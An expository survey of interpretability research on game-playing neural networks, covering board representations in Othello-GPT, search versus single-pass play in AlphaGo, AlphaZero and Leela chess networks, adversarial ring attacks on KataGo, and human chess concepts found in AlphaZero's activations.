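In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Four discs start in the centre, and Black moves first. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour. All the trapped discs then change colour, so one move can alter squares some distance away, and a disc may change colour many times in a game.

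*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) treats each game as a sentence of up to 60 words. Each word is a move, and there are 60 possible words, one for each square outside the centre. The network was trained, like any language model, to predict the next word. It has eight layers and computes a vector of 512 numbers for each move. The vectors for the 60 words started out random, so nothing in the input indicated that C4 is next to B4.

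Li and colleagues trained one copy on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on most of a collection of about 140,000 championship games. On new games, the first copy's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time and the second copy's 5.17 per cent, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, they removed every game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and trained a new copy on 20 million of the remaining games. Its predictions were still illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time.

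### Reading and changing the squares

The researchers then trained probes to tell from the vector whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes for the copy trained on random games were wrong about at least 20 per cent of squares in every layer. Their best error rate on an untrained network was about 27 per cent, so training had apparently added little. The error rate of non-linear probes, which were small networks with a hidden layer, fell to 1.7 per cent in the seventh layer but stayed above 25 per cent on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network encodes the board, but not as directions.

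To find out whether the network uses this code, they changed one square in the middle of a forward pass. They kept all the weights fixed and repeatedly adjusted the activation vector x:

x′ = x − α · ∂L/∂x

Here L measures how far the probe's reading is from the altered board, and α sets the size of the step. Changing the vector in only one layer was not enough. In one example, the next layer restored the original disc because later layers also draw on the unaltered vectors of earlier moves. The researchers repeated the change in every later layer and then let the network predict a move.

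If the altered board has N legal moves, the network should give those moves its N highest probabilities. Li and colleagues counted an error for each illegal move in the network's top N and each legal move missing from it. On 1,000 altered boards that can occur in a real game, the average was 0.12 errors per board. Each illegal move in the top N displaces a legal one and so counts as two errors, which means there was about one illegal move per 17 boards. The network's original predictions, scored against the altered boards, averaged 2.68 errors.

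Another 1,000 boards were ones that no legal game can reach. The average on these was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 for the original predictions. This is the strongest result in the study because the network cannot have memorised which moves were legal on these boards. It must have worked out the legal moves from the altered squares.

The same method shows which squares affect a given prediction. In the copy trained on random games, the probability of a move depended almost entirely on the squares that made it legal. In the copy trained on championship games, many other squares also affected the probability, as would be expected if it had learned which moves experts prefer.

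### "Mine" and "yours"

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same trained network but tested whether probes could identify a disc as belonging to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. Linear probes for black, white and empty had classified 62 to 75 per cent of squares correctly, depending on the layer. Linear probes for mine, yours and empty classified 91 per cent correctly in the earliest layer and 99.6 per cent in the best, slightly better than the non-linear probes for colour.

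The first two moves of a game show how the codes differ. Black starts on D4 and E5, and White on D5 and E4. Black plays C5, which turns D5 black. White answers with E6, which turns E5 white.

| Square | Start, Black to move | After C5, White to move | After E6, Black to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4 | black, mine | black, yours | black, mine |
| E4 | white, yours | white, mine | white, yours |
| D5 | white, yours | black, yours | black, mine |
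| E5 | black, mine | black, yours | white, yours |

D4 stays black throughout, but its label changes on every move because the turn changes. D5 changes colour on the first move and keeps its label. Let c be 1 for a black disc, −1 for a white one and 0 for an empty square, and let t be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The code for mine and yours is then

m = t · c

and multiplying by t again gives c = t · m. A linear probe can add up weighted numbers but cannot multiply one by another. If the network has a direction for m, that direction indicates black on Black's turns and white on White's, so it is useless to a linear probe for colour. A non-linear probe can learn the multiplication, provided the vector also encodes whose turn it is.

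A rough calculation fits this explanation. Discs fill a little over half the squares on average over a full game, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colours at random would be right about 73 per cent of the time. The linear probes for colour reached 75 per cent in Nanda and colleagues' study and just under 80 per cent in Li and colleagues'. A linear probe for colour should do much better if trained and tested only on positions with Black to move, because "black" and "mine" then mean the same thing.

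The relative code also suits the task. Whichever colour is moving, a move is legal if it traps a line of "yours" discs between the new disc and a "mine" disc, so the same weights can serve both players.

Li and colleagues' linear probes tested two assumptions at once: that the network encodes the board as directions, and that colour is the feature it encodes. The second assumption was wrong, which made a linear code look non-linear. Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. But the freedom to redefine a feature can also make the linear representation hypothesis too easy to defend. They give the example of a unit that encodes the square of the distance between two objects. Its code is non-linear for distance but linear for squared distance, which appears in Newton's law of gravity. A new definition therefore needs evidence beyond a better probe score.

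Their evidence came from editing the model's activations. To turn a disc from "yours" into "mine", they added the probe's direction for "mine" to the activation vector in every layer. This left 0.10 errors per board, against 0.12 for Li and colleagues' more elaborate procedure. Adding the direction for "empty" erased a disc and left 0.02 errors per board. *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) also reports near-perfect results from simple edits along the directions of linear probes.

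Linear directions also let Nanda and colleagues trace part of the calculation. The network works out which squares are empty almost at once, since every word in the input names a square that a disc now fills. Some attention heads, the parts that combine information from different moves, draw only on "my" moves and others only on "yours". The network also has a direction for discs that the latest move flipped. When the researchers subtracted this direction for one such disc, the predicted moves shifted towards those of a board on which the disc had not flipped, and errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49. The discs that flip are the ones whose labels stay the same, as D5 shows in the table.

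### The same code in other models

In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Zhang, Hazineh and Chiu also found a linear code for the opponent's discs that affects the predicted moves. The code appears even in a network with one layer and one attention head, and is stronger in networks with more layers. This suggests that the result is not an accident of one network's design.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2, on Othello. They report that the models learned highly similar board features, and that accuracy reached 99 per cent in a test of the board layout that used no labelled examples. They consider this much stronger evidence than the earlier studies provided. Finding similar features in seven models makes an accident of one design unlikely, but it doesn't show how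 any of the models computes the board, or whether it uses the whole board to choose a move.

### Neurons that follow local rules

A person would follow a game of Othello by updating the board after each move. Othello-GPT cannot do this in a single forward pass because it has only eight layers for up to 60 moves, so it has to process many moves in parallel.

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), found that many neurons do this with rules about a few squares. When a player has just placed a disc on A4 and discs already fill B4 and C4, one neuron in an early layer becomes active and pushes the code for B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours", meaning they belong to the player who has just moved. This is a sensible guess, because A4 is on the edge and the move may well have trapped discs along that line. But the rule doesn't depend on the discs' colours, and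 the move might have been legal because of a different line. Other neurons must correct such mistakes for the final board to be right.

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) searched systematically for such rules. For each neuron they trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict how active the neuron would be. The questions could be about the contents of each square, the last move and the discs it had flipped. Each tree was at most four questions deep. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the tree accounted for more than 70 per cent of the variation in the neuron's activity.

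Singh and colleagues then tested whether these neurons do what the trees describe. The network still predicted legal moves well when they replaced the neurons' values with the trees' predictions, but did much worse when they removed the neurons. They also switched off only the neurons for one pattern, such as a diagonal that makes H3 legal. For squares outside the central four by four, the move's probability fell to below 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of cases, compared with 0.8 per cent when a different pattern made the same move legal. So the neurons are fairly specific, but in most cases the network still gave the move a substantial probability without them, so it must have other ways of finding the move. Singh and colleagues cite work by Jim Maar on circuits that carry changes of ownership from move to move and don't fit such local rules.

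Another of their tests supports the idea of a shared board. They removed the directions that a probe used for each square and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe was 33 per cent accurate, no better than guessing, compared with 99.4 per cent for the original. This means the network has only one linear code for the board, at least at that layer. Many separate rules can contribute to this code, and other neurons can then use it to find legal moves.

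The network does not always seem to need the full board to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues checked in which layer the board and the legal moves first became correct. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves were sometimes correct in an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end. Most empty squares are legal moves by then, so a simpler rule may be enough. But changing the network's internal code for the board also changed its predictions in late positions, with 0.11 errors per board, compared with 1.99 without the change. The network may use a quick rule first and then refine the answer with the board.

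### Tests for a coherent model

All this evidence concerns particular squares and neurons. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead tested whether a model's predictions are consistent with any single underlying world. They argue that a high rate of legal moves is weak evidence of such consistency. For example, in a game where players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows, they may choose any column that is not yet full. A program that always gives each column a probability of one seventh has no information about the grid, but its next move is legal in over 99 per cent of positions.

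Their two tests check more than the next move. The first checks that the model allows the same continuations after two lists of moves that lead to the same position. The second checks that, when two lists lead to different positions, the model finds a continuation that is legal after only one of them.

Vafa and colleagues first applied the tests to models trained on directions for taxi routes in Manhattan. One model, trained on shortest routes, made nearly all legal turns, and a linear probe identified the current intersection 91 per cent of the time. But when two routes led to the same intersection with the same destination, the model usually allowed different continuations, scoring 0.10 out of 1 on the first test. Without detours, 99 per cent of its routes were valid. This fell to 69 per cent when the researchers replaced 1 per cent of its turns with random legal ones, and to 8 per cent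 when they replaced 10 per cent. So a model can fail on unfamiliar routes even when a probe accurately identifies the current state.

Of the two copies of Othello-GPT from Li and colleagues' study, the one trained on championship games failed both tests and began making illegal moves as soon as the researchers forced unexpected moves on it. The copy trained on random games did well on both tests and played almost entirely legal games after such moves. The championship copy was trained on far fewer games, which contained few strange positions. Its training also favored giving legal but bad moves a low probability, which may have lowered its test scores but would not explain its illegal moves after the forced ones.

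So the network in which researchers changed the board most successfully also behaves as if it had a coherent board. A later paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), gave a less favourable answer. It tested whether a model trained on Othello uses the board when it learns something new. The researchers gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the model further on a small set of move lists labelled according to the boards they lead to, and looked at how it labelled other lists. They repeated this with many sets of labels. A model that relies on the board should give two lists the same label if they lead to the same board, but should not do so consistently if they lead to different boards.

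Training a network of the same general type as Othello-GPT on Othello games did not improve either score. The trained network scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, compared with 0.71 for a network with no such training, and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, compared with 0.84. In four other designs, training on Othello raised the first score but lowered the second.

Vafa and colleagues suggest that the models group boards by which moves are legal. Two different boards can have the same legal moves, and a model that only has to predict the next move gains little immediate benefit from telling them apart. In every design, the models were more likely to give two different boards the same label if they shared the same legal moves. When the researchers trained a model to output the whole board, its board often had some wrong squares but exactly the right legal moves.

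This does not contradict the earlier interventions. A vector can encode the board alongside other information, such as the last move and which discs have just flipped, and further training on a few examples may pick up any of it. A probe shows that the board is available, while this test measures whether the model relies on it by default. The models were also newly trained, and the paper puts their rate of legal predictions at about 90 per cent in one place and nearly 100 per cent in another. At 90 per cent, they would be far less accurate than Li and colleagues' network. Still, models that scored better on the test also learned to answer new questions about the board more easily, such as which colour has more discs.

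A board model explains why changing one square in the network's encoded board produces the right moves even when the new board is impossible. That should not happen if the network only linked patterns of past moves to legal replies. Local rules explain why some neurons respond to only a few squares, why correct moves can appear before a correct board does, and why the network can encode a wrong board yet predict the right legal moves. The two accounts conflict only if a board model has to be a compact procedure that works the same way everywhere. In the best-supported description of the network trained on random games, many local rules write to one shared code for the board, and many others read from it. A reader commenting on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* suggested that this may be close to the best method available to a network of this design.

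## Choosing a move without search in Go and chess

A program that plays Go or chess has to find good moves, whereas Othello-GPT only has to predict legal ones. For decades, programs found good moves by tree search, which examines possible continuations move by move. Neural networks can now judge a position well enough to play strongly without a search program, although search still makes them much stronger. Researchers have found signs of a short calculation inside one chess network. Go networks badly misjudge some positions that amateurs handle easily.

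### Evaluating a position by hand

In principle, a program could play perfectly by following every line of play to the end. A chess position has about 35 legal moves and a game lasts about 80 turns, so there are roughly 35⁸⁰, or 10¹²³, lines to check. Go has about 250 legal moves per position and 150 turns per game, which gives about 10³⁶⁰. These are too many to check, so programs stop each line early and estimate who is winning from the position reached.

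In chess, people can write useful rules by hand for estimating how good a position is. Beginners learn that a knight or bishop is worth three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, combined more than 8,000 factors of this kind, according to the computer scientist Michael Nielsen in *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?* For example, a rook lost some value if a pawn of its own colour stood in front of it, but less if that pawn could move out of the way by capturing. Deep Blue then searched an enormous number of positions for the sequence of moves that led to the best estimate.

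Go players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid and try to surround territory. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling the last empty point next to it. Every stone is worth the same, so counting them is a poor way to judge who is ahead. A position's strength depends on which groups will survive and how they support each other, and distant stones can affect both. Strong players say a position has "good shape", but decades of work produced no formula for it. From 2006, programs partly avoided the problem with Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates a position's value by playing many partly random games from it and counting the wins. The best of these programs reached strong amateur level.

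### AlphaGo's two kinds of network

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program whose policy network takes a position and gives each legal move a probability. DeepMind first trained this 13-layer network to predict the next move in about 30 million positions from games between strong players on a Go server. In new positions, it predicted 57.0 per cent of moves correctly, compared with 44.4 per cent for the best earlier program. Its input included some facts calculated in advance, such as how many empty points were next to a group of stones and whether a ladder, a forced chase across the board, would succeed. With only the board and the recent moves as input, it still predicted 55.7 per cent correctly.

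Predicting human moves is not the same as winning, so they then had a copy of the network play against its own earlier versions. If z is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, each weight ρ changes after a game in proportion to

z · ∂ log p(a | s) / ∂ρ

for every move a that the network chose in a position s. Moves from won games become more probable and moves from lost games less so. The improved network beat the original in more than 80 per cent of games.

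The value network outputs a number v(s) that estimates the final result z, and training reduces the squared error (z − v(s))². Silver and colleagues first trained it on every position from the human games. Successive positions differ by one stone but share the same result, so the network memorised games, and its error was 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on new ones. They then generated 30 million games between copies of the policy network and took one position from each. The error became 0.226 on training positions and 0.234 on new ones, so the network was no longer just memorising. A single forward pass was nearly as accurate as playing out many games with the strong policy network, and took 15,000 times less computation.

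### How the search uses them

AlphaGo's search keeps three numbers for each move a in a position s: the policy network's probability P, the number of times N that the search has tried the move, and the average result Q of those tries. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly takes the move with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

The sum runs over all moves b in the position, and AlphaGo used c = 5. The first term favours moves that have worked well so far. The second is a bonus for moves that the policy network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. In this invented example the search has made 100 visits, so the square root is 10:

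| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 70 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.30 | 25 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| C | 0.10 | 5 | −0.10 | 0.83 | 0.73 |

The policy network gives A the highest probability, but B has had better results in the search so far, so the search tries B next. If two more visits leave B's average unchanged, its total drops just below C's, and the search tries C. A move with a probability of 0.001 would have a bonus of only 0.05 before its first visit, so the search would not try it for a long time. This is how the policy network narrows the search from 250 legal moves to a few.

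When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo evaluates it in two ways. The value network gives v, and a much faster and cruder policy plays the game to the end, with result z. AlphaGo averages v and z and uses the average to update Q for every move on the path. When its search time runs out, it plays the move it has visited most often. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none, and in March 2016 a later version defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

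### Nielsen's argument

Soon after the match with Lee, Nielsen argued that AlphaGo was a bigger advance than Deep Blue because of how it evaluated positions. Deep Blue's formula mostly encoded what chess players already knew, whereas AlphaGo's networks were produced by billions of tiny automatic adjustments. He thought the developers had found a way of "bottling something very like that intuitive sense" by which Go players recognise good shape. He expected similar networks to be useful wherever people can recognise something but cannot write down rules for it, such as artistic style.

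He also gave reasons for caution. People use "intuition" for many different mental activities, so success with one kind doesn't guarantee success with others. Tiny changes to pictures can fool image classifiers. AlphaGo also needed to learn from about 150,000 human games, far more than a person does.

If the networks have something like a sense of shape, they should play reasonably well without search. Silver and colleagues tested this by letting AlphaGo's policy network choose moves directly. It won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. Earlier networks trained only on human games had won 11 per cent. But Pachi played at amateur level, as did the policy network by Nielsen's estimate, and AlphaGo needed search to beat professionals.

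### Playing strength with and without search

The Elo scale turns results into ratings. A player rated g points above an opponent should score on average

1 / (1 + 10^(−g/400))

per game, which is about 0.76 for a gap of 200 points and 0.91 for a gap of 400. The table gives ratings for several programs with and without tree search.

| Program | Game | Network alone | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
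| AlphaGo | Go | 1,517 | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Go | 3,055 | 5,185 |
| AlphaZero | Chess | 1,777 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | Chess | 2,292 | 2,858 |

The Go and chess ratings come from different tournaments, so they are not comparable. The chess programs had only 400 simulations per move, and more would probably widen the gaps between their ratings with and without search.

AlphaGo Zero started from random play and used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, gave it one network with two outputs, the move probabilities p and the value v. In each position of a practice game, the program ran a search and recorded how often it visited each move, as a list of probabilities π. Leaving out a small penalty on large weights, training then reduced

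(z − v)² − Σ π log p

so the network learned to predict the result of the search in one forward pass. The improved network made the next search stronger, and so on. DeepMind (2017) reported that the program beat an earlier champion-defeating version of AlphaGo by 100 games to none.

A similar network trained on human games predicted professional moves better than AlphaGo Zero's did, but played worse. Ladders are among the first things people learn about Go, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training. This may be because a person can follow a ladder one forced move at a time, while a network without search has to judge the whole sequence at once.

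A single forward pass can reach a high standard of play. By the Elo formula, AlphaGo Zero's network alone would win about 37 per cent of games against the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, which used search and was rated 3,144. The network was still 2,130 points weaker than the full program with search. That implies about one win in 200,000 games, though the formula gives only a rough estimate for so large a gap.

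### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried to train a network to reproduce a chess engine's judgement in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, first released as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess. For each legal move in each position, the engine Stockfish 16 searched for a twentieth of a second and estimated the chance of winning. They then trained a network with 16 layers and 270 million weights to predict the resulting 15.3 billion estimates. To play, their program runs the network once for each legal move and chooses the move with the highest estimate, without examining any replies.

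The network solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles, each requiring a sequence of correct moves. Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so it could not have solved most of them from memory. In fast games against people on Lichess it reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs it reached only 2,299, compared with 2,713 for the Stockfish setting that supplied its training data.

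Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the difference. People resign lost positions while programs play on, the two groups rarely play each other and so their ratings may not match, and programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. Playing on matters because the network sometimes fails to finish a won game. It keeps no plan from one turn to the next, so when several moves all look certain to win, it can switch between them without making progress. The researchers therefore let Stockfish choose when the five best moves all had estimates above 99 per cent, so the grandmaster rating includes some help from search in positions that were already winning.

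Newer networks are stronger. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the team behind Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, describes a design that Ruoss and colleagues say outperforms theirs at a similar size. In one example, a network of this kind finds the only move that draws, by building a fortress, which is a defence that the stronger side cannot break. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) rates BT4, a later Leela network, at grandmaster strength in a single forward pass. In the paper's own match, BT4 won all five games against a person rated above 2,100, but this is weak evidence of grandmaster strength, because a player only 200 points stronger than that person would also win all five about a quarter of the time. The strongest engines still search. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality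 in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes Stockfish 17, which combines search with a small evaluation network, as the strongest.

### A future move inside Leela

"Without search" means that no separate program examines possible future moves, but the network itself might still look ahead. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) looks for evidence of this in an earlier Leela policy network, which has 15 layers and a Lichess rating above 2,600 without search. The network computes a separate vector for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could look for information about a move in the vectors for the squares it involves.

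Researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept the 22,500 that the Leela network solved but a smaller, weaker version did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The network receives only the starting position and must choose the knight move. If it looks ahead, its vector for the square h4 should contain information about the rook.

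To test this, they made a small change to the position in each puzzle, such as removing a piece, that altered Leela's choice but had little effect on the weaker network. They then ran the original position again, replacing the vector for one square in one layer with the vector from the changed position, and measured the effect on the log odds of the right move, log(p / (1 − p)). In layer 10, replacing the vector for the square where the follow-up move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. When they excluded the squares of the first move, the follow-up and the changed piece, replacing the vector for the most important remaining square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

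The researchers also found an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the follow-up's square back to the square of the first move. Setting that connection to zero, one of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had much less effect. Other heads link squares that a particular piece could move between. The researchers identified 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. When they blocked the heads for the piece due to land on the follow-up's square from carrying information out of that square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles that continued beyond the follow-up. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

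Finally, they trained a probe to identify the follow-up. Given the square t where the first move lands, it computes a score for every square y from the two squares' vectors:

h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t

Training sets the tables of numbers U and V. The highest-scoring square was correct in 92 per cent of puzzles, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on a network with random weights. The probe shows that the future move can be read from the vectors, and the interventions show that the network uses information stored on that move's square.

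Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that seemed to need look-ahead and that Leela solved, so the figures don't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary play. In 83 per cent of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the rest. They followed only one line of play per puzzle and did not test whether the network compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that Leela considers several lines and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles where the network ends up giving the right move little probability, and argues that it can still look ahead in these cases, but its learned preferences for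 other moves outweigh the result.

These results make it hard to separate recognising a pattern from calculating. In the rook example, the middle layers encode the rook's arrival on h4, an attention head passes this information to g6, and the last layers use it to choose the knight move. That resembles a short calculation, although the network doesn't output the steps. The network has a fixed number of layers, so unlike tree search, it cannot spend longer on a difficult position.

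The training data makes the distinction even less clear. AlphaGo Zero's network learned from its own searches, this version of Leela learned from the searches of an earlier model, and Ruoss and colleagues' network learned from Stockfish's. These networks therefore learned to judge in one pass much of what a program had first worked out by search.

### Attacks on KataGo

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself and plays far better than any person when it uses search. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents solely to beat it. These opponents could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights, and they learned only from their own moves in games against a fixed copy of KataGo.

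The first successful opponent tricked KataGo into passing too early. The game ends when both players pass, and under the scoring rules in use, KataGo got no points for territory that still contained stray enemy stones. The trick worked in 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search, but a simple rule about when to pass stopped it completely.

The next attack was much harder to stop. The attacking program gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. Training this program took about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. It plays Go poorly and loses to human amateurs. A Go expert on the research team learned the method from its games and, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 per cent of the time. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional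 would almost never lose.

In games that it loses this way, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. Search helps less than one might expect, probably because it relies on the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches. If a line of play stops before the capture, the search includes the network's mistaken estimate in its average. With 10 million visits per move, which take over an hour on high-end home hardware, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of games.

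KataGo's developers began training it on ring positions in December 2022. The table gives the attackers' results before and after such defences, including those tested in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024).

| KataGo version | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | original ring attack | no search | 100% |
| 2022 | original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
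| May 2023, trained on ring positions | original ring attack | 32 | 0 of 50 games |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more such training | retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, more such training | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | new ring attack | 512 | 81% |

Each defence worked against the attack that KataGo had trained on but failed against a new variant. Training the attack in the last row took less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the defender, though the attack became less effective when KataGo searched more. Tseng and colleagues found another weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot legally recapture. An attack that exploited this beat the December 2023 version in 91 per cent of games at 512 visits. So by 2024 the defences had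 made KataGo harder to attack but had not made it safe.

One possible cause was the network's design, which applies the same weights to each small patch of the board, as InceptionV1 does with an image. But when Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer, a different type of network, to play Go at a professional level, ring attacks beat it too. They suspect the cause is self-play. Such rings may rarely arise when a program only plays opponents like itself, so its training does little to correct its judgement of them.

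KataGo's estimates are therefore reliable in the kinds of positions that arise in its own games, but its confidence doesn't fall when a position is unlike them. A ring of stones is plain to see, unlike the pixel changes that fool image classifiers, and people can quickly tell a beginner how to defend against it. The later variants differ mainly in the size of the ring and the stones inside it, and to a person they pose the same problem, but KataGo's training on one variant did not carry over well to the next.

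Tseng and colleagues conclude that these programs don't represent the ring as a feature, but measurements by Wang and colleagues make that less certain. They compared KataGo's activations on two positions that differed by one stone, which completed the ring in only one of them. The activations were similar up to layer 25, but in layer 26 a few groups of units differed strongly, and the later training on ring positions had changed the same groups. So the network responds to something about the ring, and the error may lie in how it uses that information to predict whether the stones will survive.

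## Chess concepts in AlphaZero and what grandmasters learned from them

AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that extended AlphaGo Zero's method to chess, learned only from games against itself. Researchers can still read many of the concepts that chess players use from its activation vectors, such as king safety. They have also searched the network for ideas that do not appear in human games, and used puzzles to teach these to four world-class grandmasters. All four then found more of AlphaZero's moves than before. But with so few players and no comparison group, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from learning those ideas.

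### Reading human concepts from the network

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues studied the network without its search to capture the "intuitive" side of its play. They define a concept as any rule that turns a position into a number. A simple rule gives 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Other concepts come from Stockfish 8, an engine whose hand-written evaluation adds up scores for material (the value of the pieces), mobility (how freely they can move), king safety, threats and so on. The researchers wrote another 116 concepts themselves.

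For each concept they trained a linear probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games. The main part of the network has 20 layers with 16,384 units each, so a probe could easily fit accidents of its training positions. To prevent this, they penalised large weights. For a concept with a range of values, the probe minimises

(1/N) Σ (w · z + b − c)² + λ Σ |wᵢ|

where z is the activation vector, c is the concept's true value and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes most weights to zero, so the probe reads only a small share of the units. The researchers then scored it on 30,000 other positions:

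r² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0.

The researchers trained probes on every layer and at many saved stages of training, so the results include two controls, a probe on the raw input and one on a network with random weights. Many concepts were hard to predict from either control but much easier from the trained network. After 64,000 training steps, probes predicted Stockfish's overall score with an r² above 0.75 after ten layers.

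Prediction accuracy usually rises over the first ten layers and then levels off. But for whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move, accuracy keeps rising through the whole network. This suggests that the network computes at least one move ahead, as the later experiments also found for Leela.

For some other concepts, including threats and Stockfish's material score, probe accuracy peaks in an early layer of the trained network and then falls. The network may use this information and then discard it, or later layers may encode it in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

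McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe's estimate of Stockfish's score was furthest off. In all 12 where the estimate was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation doesn't need to account for such a capture because its search continues until an exchange of pieces is over. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the capture.

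### Concepts and openings that appear together

AlphaZero trained for a million steps, but many of the concepts became predictable within a short period near the start. Its opening moves also changed suddenly during that period.

| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0 to 25,000 | The network gives all opening moves roughly equal probability |
| 10,000 to 30,000 | It learns most of what it will learn about the value of material |
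| About 32,000 | Many concepts become much easier to predict from its activations |
| 25,000 to 60,000 | It adopts standard openings |
| 128,000 | The values it gives the pieces are close to those in chess books |

To find the values of the pieces, the researchers used the difference between the two sides' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens to predict the network's estimate of who was winning. They then did the same with Stockfish's broader concepts. Material mattered early in training, while king safety, threats and mobility became important only from about 32,000 steps. Unlike the probes, this method connects the concepts to the network's output, but the connection is only a correlation.

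Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, described much the same order before seeing the other results. He studied games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He thought the version at 16,000 steps had only a crude grasp of material and the version at 32,000 steps had a solid one. He thought the main improvement after that was in judging attacks on the king.

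The openings changed just as quickly. After White moves the king's pawn two squares, Black has 20 possible replies. The untrained network gave four of the most popular a combined probability of 20 per cent, the level expected by chance. Between 25,000 and 60,000 training steps, this rose to 80 per cent. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network had to learn what pieces are worth and why mobility matters before it could recognise a good opening. The timing is consistent with this, but they did not test it, for example by delaying one kind of learning to see whether the other was also delayed. They also note that the timing depends on training settings, such as how often the program updates the network that plays the practice games.

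AlphaZero learned in a similar order in a second training run, but its preferred openings sometimes differed between runs. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, experts consider two of Black's replies about equally good. After a million steps, the networks from two of four training runs gave one reply a probability of about 90 per cent, while those from the remaining two strongly preferred the alternative. So a strong network can have preferences that are not necessary for playing well.

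### What the probes cannot establish

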